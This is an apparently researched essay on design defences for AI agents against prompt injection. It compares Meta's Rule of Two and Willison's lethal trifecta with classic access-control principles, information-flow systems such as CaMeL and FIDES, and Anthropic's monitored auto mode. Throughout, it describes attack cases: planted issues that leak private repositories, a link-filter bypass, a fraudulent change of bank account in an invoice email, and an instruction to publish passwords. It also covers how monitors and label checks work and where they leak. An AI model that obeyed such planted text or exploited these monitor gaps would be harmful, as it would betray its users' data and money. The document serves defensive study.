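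A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains why labels alone can't enforce a rule like Meta's. A dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only when it actually deletes files, so applications must distrust labels from suppliers they don't know. Many honest suppliers provide no labels at all. The protocol treats unlabelled tools as unsafe, but applications vary in how strictly they do so. A label also describes only one tool, while the danger depends on which other tools are in the session. For example, an email search tool that is harmless in one session can complete the trifecta in another. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox wherever someone needs a guarantee.

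In March 2026, five proposals for new or related labels were open. The one closest to Meta's idea, by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. A later list from the Model Context Protocol project still shows that proposal as a draft.

Meta doesn't appear to have released the declarations it proposed. In June, Meta (2026) described a different system for its own infrastructure, in which language models rate the risk of each operation and the importance of the data it would affect. Access rules then combine these ratings with the identity of whoever is acting. For example, deleting a table of employee records is high-risk, while deleting a table of synthetic test data is not. This resembles an assessment of B and C, but the rules as described don't account for whether the agent has read anything untrusted.

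*Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same conference series, comes nearer to the idea of limiting a session. For most questions, the system it describes puts the sensitive data in a fresh container and discards the container afterwards. The agent stays outside and never sees the raw data. Results leave through a single exit, where the system checks what data they draw on and whether the person asking may see it. Neither article mentions the Agents Rule of Two.

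Others have built more similar systems. Microsoft offers a component for its Agent Framework that labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor that can block an action if it sends information to an outside recipient, was influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Those three conditions are close to Willison's, but the monitor checks them for each action, so an agent with all three capabilities can keep working until a single action would combine them.

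## Least privilege and separation of duty: what older principles cover and miss

Engineers limited what programs could do long before anyone attacked a language model, and some think the established principles already cover AI agents. Critics of Meta's post complained that it reinvented familiar security practices, and one feared that managers would take a catchy rule as permission to drop other security practices. Kearns (2026) starts from a similar position in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, arguing that developers should treat an agent as a new kind of user, with the same access controls and logging they apply to people.

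The older principles would have prevented some of the attacks described so far. They also permit agents that Meta's rule forbids.

### Least privilege and the two keys

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for computers with many users. One of them, *least privilege*, means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. If something goes wrong, those privileges limit the damage. The military practice of telling people only what they "need to know" is an example.

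*Separation of privilege* means that a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes.

*Separation of duty* applies the same idea to business. Clark and Wilson brought it to computer scientists' attention in 1987. A company divides a sensitive operation so that nobody can complete it alone. One employee might order goods, another confirm that they arrived, and a third approve the payment. An employee who wants the company to pay for nonexistent goods then needs an accomplice.

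The agent's access in the GitHub exploit clearly violated least privilege, because the job concerned one public repository but the agent could read all the private ones. Invariant Labs' policy of one repository per session limits the agent's access to roughly what the job needs.

*Fail-safe defaults*, another of the 1975 principles, means that a system should refuse everything except what someone has permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The EchoLeak attack exploited a mistake of the second kind. Microsoft's Copilot removed links in the usual form but let through a form its programmers had overlooked.

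*Least common mechanism* means that programs should share as little as possible, because anything they share may carry information between them. Applying this principle can reveal a danger that a quick count of an agent's properties can miss. In SafeDep's reconstruction of the Cline attack, the job that sorted issues shared a cache with the job that published releases, and that cache provided a path to the publishing credentials. A developer who looked only at the sorting agent's own tools could have counted untrusted input and the ability to run commands, found nothing sensitive, and concluded that the agent satisfied Meta's rule.

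Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but the reviewers may conclude that the violation doesn't matter. Meta's rule is stricter in form, because a developer whose agent has all three properties must either change the design or supervise the agent.

### The confused deputy

The closest precedent for prompt injection is an accident from the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes it as a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which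 was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to it, so it replaced the billing records with debugging information.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give programs unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. Computer scientists call these tickets "capabilities", in a narrower sense than Willison's. The compiler would hold a ticket for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user with no ticket for the billing file couldn't make the compiler overwrite it.

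The GitHub agent was a confused deputy too. The stranger who filed the issue couldn't read the private repositories, but the agent could, and it read them at the stranger's request. A programmer can work out why the compiler writes each file and attach the right authority to it, but nobody can reliably tell whose words caused a language model to make a given tool call. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expresses this difference by calling language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

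Tickets still help with agents. If the GitHub agent holds a ticket for only one repository, planted text can't give it a ticket for another. But tickets don't help when the agent's job requires every ticket an attacker would want.

### An invoice agent that needs everything it has

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might read their emailed invoices, compare them with the ledger and order payments. It can access only one mailbox, read the ledger but not alter it, and pay only suppliers. These are the narrowest permissions that let it do the job, so it satisfies least privilege.

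Without supervision, the agent breaks Meta's rule because it reads untrusted input (A), has access to private records and a sensitive system (B), and can move money (C). Anyone who can email the company can send the agent instructions to pay an invoice the company doesn't owe.

Reading strangers' email is arguably a privilege, but least privilege wouldn't remove it here, because the invoices come by email and the job requires reading them. Least privilege only checks whether the job needs each permission, so it misses the danger that comes from having these permissions together.

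An agent can also satisfy Meta's rule while violating least privilege. Suppose an agent installs updates on ten web servers but has administrator rights on every computer in the company. It reads only instructions from the company's own engineers, so it has B and C without A, and Meta's rule lets it run unsupervised. Its access extends far beyond the ten servers it updates, so one mistaken command could erase the payroll records.

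Neither rule implies the other, so a developer has to check both, as Meta advises. Checking least privilege is harder when nobody knows the job in advance. The invoice agent has one task, but a general assistant may have to book flights and search old contracts, so its developer can defend almost any permission as something a user might need. A reviewer can still determine whether the assistant has A, B and C.

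This is the best answer to the critics who saw nothing new in Meta's rule. It also agrees with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *psychological acceptability*: people make errors when they must translate their aims into an unfamiliar language. Asking three questions about a design is easier than analyzing every permission.

The lethal trifecta fits the invoice agent less well, because the agent's greatest danger is a wrong payment rather than a leak. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish three kinds of security violation: someone reads information without permission, changes it without permission, or prevents others from using it. Willison's trifecta covers only the first kind, while Meta's rule covers all three.

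### What least privilege achieved in a medical application

Kearns measured the effect of narrower permissions in an application that writes medical reports, including a judgement on whether the patient has Covid-19. The original design gave one agent every available tool, while the new design gave each agent a short list of permitted tools and less data. Kearns tested the designs with five models in 500 attack trials. Some attacks placed instructions in the patient's notes, and others placed them in the reference material that the system searched. A third kind altered requests on their way from the user's browser, but the new design made such changes impossible.

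Attacks through the reference material succeeded 31% of the time against the old design and 10% against the new one. For attacks through instructions in the notes, the success rate fell from 42% to 25%. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, despite the restrictions.

Kearns's results vary with the goal of the attack. The success rate of attacks aimed outside the report, such as those trying to disclose data or misuse a tool, fell from 21.7% to 2.5% with the new design, and no patient's record leaked. But of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the new design, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis.

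Kearns made this division only after running the trials, and he doesn't attribute the gains to any single change. Most of the five models were also small and inexpensive, so a stronger model might resist more of the attacks. But one would expect this pattern, because an agent that can write diagnoses can also write wrong ones, even after its unnecessary permissions are removed.

Kearns concludes that something other than the language model has to verify the reports. Whether Meta's rule would require this depends on whether a report counts as a change of state. If the agent saves the report in the patient's file, it changes state and has all three properties, so it needs supervision. If the agent only shows the report to a doctor, a false diagnosis counts as misinformation in an answer, which Meta considers less serious and leaves outside the rule, even though the patient could get the wrong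 treatment in either case.

### Splitting the invoice agent in two

Separation of duty deals with the invoice agent better than least privilege does, because it restricts combinations of capabilities. The company can replace the agent with a *reader*, which opens the suppliers' emails but can't pay anyone, and a *payer*, which has access to the ledger and the payment system but never opens an email.

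The result depends on what the reader may pass on. Suppose it writes the payer a summary in prose. An attacker emails an invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks and needs €9,000 in the new account today. The reader repeats this, either because the email hijacked it or because it summarized the email accurately. The payer now has the attacker's words in its context window, along with access to the ledger and the payment system, so it has A, B and C, as the original agent did.

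Dividing a task between two employees works because a thief has to corrupt or deceive two people, each with their own judgement. If two agents run the same model, text that deceives one is likely to deceive the other. An attacker can also write a message that works on two different models. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys therefore protect against a single deception only if it can't obtain both keys.

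Now suppose the reader may pass on only two values, a supplier number from a list of 40 and an amount of up to €500. Ordinary code rejects anything else and looks up the supplier's bank account in records that the reader can't change. There are 50,000 possible amounts in whole cents, so there are 2,000,000 possible messages (40 × 50,000). Each message can therefore carry at most about 21 bits, too few for a sentence about a new bank account.

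A hijacked reader can still send false numbers. How much harm this causes depends on the other checks in the code:

| What the code accepts from the reader | The most an attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| Free text, which the payer interprets | Any payment that the payer is able to make |
| A supplier number and an amount, as often as the reader likes | €500 per message to a listed supplier, with no limit on the total |
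| The same, but only one payment per supplier each month | €20,000 a month (40 × €500), all of it to listed suppliers |
| The same, and the ledger must show an unpaid order for that supplier and amount | Payment of a genuine order too early, perhaps before the goods arrive |

The limit on the number of payments matters as much as the limit on their size. Without it, a thousand false messages could cost the company €500,000.

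In the last three rows, an outsider can cause trouble but can't receive any of the money. A dishonest supplier on the list can receive it, and with one payment a month and no check against orders, it could collect €500 each time, or €6,000 a year. A hijacked reader can also report no invoices, leaving genuine suppliers unpaid.

A small leak also remains, because a supplier sees the amount it receives, and 50,000 possible amounts are enough to encode three letters of the alphabet. The leak hardly matters if the reader sees only supplier emails, but it is a reason not to give the reader passwords.

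Taken literally, Meta's rule might still forbid this design. An attacker can influence the two numbers, so they are untrusted input, and the payer that receives them also has B and C. But the rule exists to stop an attacker from taking control of an agent, and a supplier number can't give an attacker that control. The company can also settle the question by making the payer an ordinary program, since its remaining work doesn't require a language model.

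The drawback is that people have to handle anything the form doesn't accept, such as an invoice for €800, a new supplier, or a note that half the goods will follow in May.

### When past access limits future access

The reader and the payer have fixed roles, which makes this a *static* separation. A *dynamic* separation depends on what someone has already done. For example, every clerk in an accounts department might be allowed to enter and approve payments, but not to approve a payment they entered themselves. To enforce this, the computer needs a record of who entered each payment as well as a list of each clerk's permissions. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice that security mechanisms built to the US government's evaluation criteria couldn't enforce by themselves.

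Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gives the best-known account of a dynamic limit. Their example is an analyst at a financial firm who advises companies and mustn't use one client's secrets to help a competitor. The firm groups its files by company and groups competing companies into a "conflict of interest class".

Under the Chinese Wall policy, a new analyst may open any company's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, but she can still open those of one bank of her choice. The system enforces this by recording which companies' files each analyst has opened. It grants a request if she has already opened files from that company, or if she has opened none from any company in the same class of competitors. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* describes the policy as a mixture of free choice and mandatory control.

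Fixed permissions can't provide both. With three classes of three companies each, a manager could write down the 27 permitted combinations and assign one to each analyst, but the analysts would then have no choice. Brewer and Nash also ask what happens when a colleague falls ill and an analyst has to take over his client. The manager can't safely change her permissions without knowing whether she has already opened a competitor's files, which fixed permissions don't record.

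In its simplest form, Meta's rule is static. The developer chooses AB, AC or BC before the session starts, much as the manager assigns one of the 27 combinations. The rule becomes dynamic when the agent can switch between configurations, as Meta allows, because what the agent may do next depends on what it has already read. An application that tracks which kinds of tool a session has used would also make the rule dynamic. These dynamic forms closely resemble the Chinese Wall, because the session begins with a free choice and each choice rules out others.

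The comparison also shows that a dynamic version would have to record past use of some properties but not all. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then gives up communication for access to internal systems, so it has used all three properties by the end. A system that counted them as the Chinese Wall counts opened files would refuse the last step, even though it can be safe. Because developers can reliably withdraw only property C, the system has to record for the whole session whether the agent has read untrusted text and whether it has seen private data. For C, it only has to check what the agent can do now. If all three conditions hold at once, the agent needs supervision.

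Brewer and Nash insist that the wall apply to the person rather than to each program she runs, since otherwise she could open the competitor's files by switching programs. Meta's rule applies to a single session, and the agent may start again with a fresh one. That would be a loophole for an analyst, who remembers what she read, but it is reasonable for a language model as long as the program running it saves nothing between sessions.

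If the program does save something, secrets can still get past the wall. In Brewer and Nash's example, one analyst can open the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can open those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore let an analyst write to one company's files only if she can't read another company's sensitive information. "Sanitized" information, which no longer reveals which company it belongs to, may circulate freely.

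The reader and the payer need the same kind of restriction, for a different reason. The financial firm has to remove the company's identity from its data, while the invoice system has to ensure that its data can't carry instructions. Brewer and Nash assume that data can be sanitised but don't say how. A few lines of code can sanitise a supplier number and an amount, but no known method reliably sanitises a paragraph of prose.

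Agents do have the advantage of costing less than analysts. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so each additional competitor may mean another salary. An additional agent session costs very little, so developers can divide work much more finely than an employer could, if the task allows it.

### Official guidance

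In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees with the main point of both design rules. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and he advises them to use deterministic controls to limit what a system can do instead of only trying to keep malicious text out. He also advises them to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. If the remaining risk is too great, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

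The post recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This principle, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, doesn't limit an agent to two properties out of three. Under it, the GitHub agent could have read the stranger's issue and answered it in public, as the stranger could, but it couldn't have opened the private repositories. The invoice agent would lose access to the payment system as soon as it read a supplier's email, because suppliers can't order payments from the company's account. Conflux applies much the same principle by limiting an agent to actions permitted to every author whose text it has read.

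This is a dynamic form of least privilege, and it can be stricter than Meta's rule. Meta allows an agent to summarise a stranger's email while it has access to the rest of the inbox, as long as it can't act or communicate. The stranger has no right to read that inbox, so David C's principle, applied literally, would remove the access. His example concerns "privileged tools", and he may not have meant to forbid a summary. But a developer who adopts the principle has to decide whether reading private data counts as a privilege.

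The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long included least privilege and separation of duties in its general catalogue of security controls. Those entries apply to agents as they do to other software, but they don't specify which of an agent's capabilities a developer should separate.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common risks many developers use, puts prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language models. Kearns matches his attacks to entries in that list and in a newer one for agents, including "Excessive Agency", "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Each entry covers a single weakness. The invoice agent's ability to make payments isn't excessive for its job, so a developer could consider every entry and still not ask whether the agent should have that ability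 while it reads strangers' email.

Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, told a 2026 conference that both design rules were "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" but not complete defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He said that researchers had demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the properties. This was his own assessment, which the article doesn't present as OWASP policy.

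Fogel also warned that familiar controls can fail when an agent runs the commands. He said that in some attacks an allow-list helped the attacker, because it already contained every command the attacker needed.

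## Tracking where data goes instead of counting capabilities

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. The agent reads mail that strangers may have written, has access to a private inbox and can send messages. It has all three of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so the rule requires supervision. But the employee chose the recipient, and her manager is probably entitled to read about the project. The task becomes dangerous only if a planted instruction changes what the agent sends or who receives it.

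*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) begins with a request like this one. The paper predates both design rules, but its approach implies that both are too coarse. Willison's and Meta's rules have a developer look at what an agent could do, while information-flow control uses software to follow the data and block an action only when the wrong data would reach or influence it. An agent can then have all three properties, as long as ordinary code blocks every dangerous flow. Following untrusted data in this way is called taint tracking.

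The idea goes back to work on operating systems and programming languages in the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, gives the reason for applying it to agents: "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". A message to the manager may look innocent, and a filter that reads it can't tell whether a stranger caused the agent to send it.

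### Label, combine, check

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps:

1. **Label.** Every item the agent reads gets two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.
2. **Combine.** Anything the agent derives from several items is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who could read all of them may read the result.
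3. **Check.** Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet. The agent reads both before drafting a reply to Marco, so only people allowed to read both messages may read the draft: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be in both sets and the agent could reply on its own. The emails contain no planted instructions, so leaking the figures would be the agent's own mistake. The labels also catch this kind of mistake, which Meta leaves outside its rule.

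Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone determined it, and the second allows information to go only to recipients who are permitted to read it. The second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't prevent the hijack.

In the GitHub exploit, a system that tracks data would label the stranger's issue as untrusted and the contents of the private repositories as private. Once the agent had read both, a policy would stop it from posting anything in public. The agent could still work through several private repositories in one session, which Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would forbid.

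Information-flow control helps an ordinary agent less than one might hope. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so the output has to take the combined label of the whole window. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, every later tool call counts as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, points out that such an agent could never use a mail tool that requires trusted input, because the check would always fail. With a single label for the whole window, information-flow control is not much finer than Meta's rule plus a Chinese Wall-style record of what the session has read. To do better, a developer has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

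### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this with two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on a "Dual LLM" design that Willison had proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A *privileged model* receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fixes which tools to call and how data passes between them.
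2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see what they return.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable.
4. Each variable carries tags recording its sources and its permitted readers. Before every tool call, policies check the tags. If the call fails, the interpreter can block it or, according to TechSpot, ask the user to confirm it.

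*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of design with a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries and emails the result to John Doe's address. If an attacker has sent a calendar invitation containing instructions to forward the schedule elsewhere, the model may follow them. But the address is already in the program, so the attacker can change only the body of the email.

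Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can redirect information if the recipient's address comes from untrusted data. If the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organised the last meeting of the day, an attacker could become the recipient by sending an invitation for a late meeting. CaMeL's tags are meant for this case. They show the interpreter that the address came from an outsider's invitation and that this person isn't a permitted reader of the rest of the calendar.

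Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He published the lethal trifecta two months later, so he evidently didn't think CaMeL had made such a rule unnecessary. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that CaMeL "seems like an important advance".

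### FIDES: hiding only what would contaminate the agent

A program written in advance works well when a task's steps don't depend on what the agent finds, but much less well for a request like "read my latest emails and deal with them". FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead lets the main model choose each step as it goes and selectively hides data from it.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context window has, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. Other parts of the same result stay visible. The main model can open the variable, but then the untrusted text enters its context window and the model can no longer use some tools. It can instead have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with ordinary code restricting the answer to a set format, such as yes or no.

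Suppose the user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent fetches the emails into a variable. A quarantined model checks whether any of them requests a meeting, and the main model sees only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it.

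Strictly speaking, untrusted data has now influenced the main model. FIDES can record in the label that the data is a single yes or no, and a policy can accept it because one bit can't carry an instruction. The supplier number in the divided invoice agent was safe because it couldn't carry an instruction either. An attacker can still make a false meeting appear, with details they choose. A stricter policy could require trusted details, but then the agent couldn't take any meeting from an outsider's email.

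Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. An ordinary GPT-4o agent without checks allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies off, because the main model sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions inside it. With the policies on, no attack succeeded.

The team got that zero after marking as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks used. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often developers would label data correctly. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the team discounted them after inspecting them. Across all the agents tested, the discounted cases included attacks that only altered some text without breaking a policy.

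The checks also cost a good deal of usefulness. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it, with a simple average of the four settings added:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
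| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company that now runs an agent without checks would notice the 34-percentage-point fall from the first row to the third.

Part of the loss comes from the model's trouble handling variables. Even with the policies off, FIDES with GPT-4o had a task completion rate 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. The paper's introduction puts this loss at 6.3%, without naming the model. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% in the travel setting and doubled its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks to 16%. Since o1 is now an old model, current ones would probably do better still.

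Even a better model can't complete the tasks that the policies block on purpose. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to open a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. An attacker who can write to the file can change those instructions, so information-flow control and Meta's rule both prevent the agent from following them unsupervised.

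### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted input can't trigger consequential actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't use anything it finds |
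| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Planted text can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified; the task must split into narrow questions |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts; another, without tools, reads untrusted text into variables | The planner can't respond to what the text says; the variables may hold false values |
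| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | As for a fixed plan, though the program can handle more complicated tasks |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's own words before the model composes its reply | It mainly addresses users who attack the agent themselves |

The four patterns from "plan, then execute" to "code, then execute" let an application have all three of Meta's properties. An assistant built on any of them can read strangers' mail, search private files and send the result to someone. The action selector comes close to having all three, since its tools may process untrusted data, but the model never reads that data. Context minimisation addresses a different threat, such as a customer trying to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount.

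A developer has to apply a pattern at every step. In the paper's map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file decides whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly included. This holds if the agent just attaches the files. If the model that writes the email also reads the files to summarise them, the attacker's text again reaches a model that can send mail.

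Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these patterns prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Among their ten case studies, the office assistant for email and calendars could use three of the patterns, but they suggest only the Dual LLM pattern for the software engineering agent. They agree with Willison about general-purpose agents but disagree about agents with a narrower job, where they would keep all three capabilities and restrict how data moves between them.

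### Whether Meta should have mentioned taint tracking

In an online discussion of Meta's post, one programmer was puzzled that it didn't mention taint tracking. The programmer argued that if an agent that has read untrusted text changes a record, the record becomes untrusted too, and a system that tracks the data will detect this. Combining the lethal trifecta with taint tracking therefore seemed to the programmer more general and more practical than the Rule of Two. Another participant replied that Meta's rule was a step forward "purely as a communication tool".

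That reply concedes that labels are more precise, but it is a fair defence, because a person who connects a few MCP servers at home can apply Meta's rule but can't write an interpreter.

Counting capabilities is simpler, but it means that every action of an agent with all three properties needs supervision, including harmless ones. A label check interrupts the user only when data is about to go where it shouldn't.

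The two approaches are also compatible. A label check enforced by ordinary code could well qualify as the supervision Meta requires. A developer could use Meta's three questions to find the agents that need protection, then use information-flow control to protect them.

### Labels, failed tasks and hidden influence

Microsoft offers a program that adds labels and policies to existing MCP servers, but for each tool the developer must still describe the structure of its output, write a function that passes labels from input to output, and write or choose a policy.

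Mistakes in tracking data can be hard to notice. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and Microsoft asks developers whether the default should be stricter. *ACaM* (2026), which traces data through an agent's source code before deployment, is more cautious and marks whatever it can't resolve as unknown.

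Even a deliberately chosen label can be wrong. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable as long as only colleagues write there. But if a company automatically copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, as the company in Willison's Jira example did with support messages, a stranger's text is labeled as trusted and passes every integrity check.

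Labels also tend to become more restrictive as a session goes on. In Microsoft's version, one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled ways to relax labels when safe, and adds that existing methods slow agents down substantially.

The evidence on failed tasks is mixed. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) cites the AgentDyn benchmark, on which CaMeL completed 0% of open-ended tasks. *Agent-Sentry* presents a competing system, so its choice of figure may be biased, but the result is plausible for a design that plans everything in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that the design can work for agents that operate a computer through its screen, even though a fixed plan might be expected to fail quickly there. The main difficulty is again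 tasks that depend on data. When the request leaves the starting situation unclear, the plan has to cover many more possibilities, which raises costs and lowers performance.

CaMeL is also limited by its restricted Python, in which programs can't define their own functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). The paper's alternative, TACIT, uses the type system of the language Scala to check an agent's code before it runs, and so allows more elaborate programs.

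Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can stop private data from passing directly into something an attacker can see, but an attacker may still learn from *which* actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent opens a clinic's public website only if the user's private mail mentions an illness. The request contains no private data, but whoever runs the website learns one bit of information. Twenty such decisions could distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to reveal a six-digit code. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

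False content is a more everyday problem. A commenter in an online discussion of *CaMeL* objected that it does not protect against attacks meant to misinform the reader. In Kearns's medical application, most of the attacks that still succeeded changed a diagnosis. A diagnosis has to depend on the patient's notes, so a system that tracks data would allow information to flow from the notes to the report.

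### From research to products

In spring 2026, McKerchar wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, for the security company Sophos, that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as programs that used neither. He advised companies to rely on sandboxes, restricted network access and similar controls in the meantime.

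Part of this was out of date by 20 May, when Microsoft announced that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. The announcement describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues and can read and write files and post comments. A planted instruction tells it to read a file of passwords and publish them. The agent may read the file, but because the contents are private, the framework blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and uses a quarantined model to read it, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

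By mid-June, Microsoft and GitHub had also added labels to GitHub's MCP server and to Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. Copilot CLI keeps one label for the whole context window and doesn't separate the two models, so it uses the simplest form of information-flow control.

McKerchar's claim about CaMeL itself therefore still seems to hold after these releases, since neither product has the privileged model write a complete program in advance. His broader claim holds for the finished agents he listed, but no longer for the kits developers use to build agents. All of these features are optional and experimental. Copilot CLI's version covers only some of the tools in GitHub's own MCP server and none from other suppliers, so it can't yet protect users who combine servers from several sources, who need it most.

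## Relying on hardened models and automatic monitors

Both design rules assume that a well-written attack can hijack any model. Some people at the AI companies think the best models of 2026 have made this assumption out of date. They train a model to ignore planted instructions and use a second system to check its actions. Then they let one agent read untrusted text, see private data and act without asking for approval.

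Anthropic relies on a hardened model and automatic monitoring in its coding agent, Claude Code. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that the success rate of attacks "drops to ~0" when a well-trained model, detectors for planted instructions and an automatic monitor work together. Willison (2026) reports that when Anthropic published its evidence in August 2026, its engineer Thariq Shihipar said the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

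### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and every command. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which software makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

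Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two checks. The first is a detector that scans the web pages, files and other tool results the agent reads for attempts to hijack the model, and adds a warning to the context window if it finds one.

The second check covers the agent's actions. Before a tool call takes effect, a classifier assesses whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and whether it fits the user's request. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

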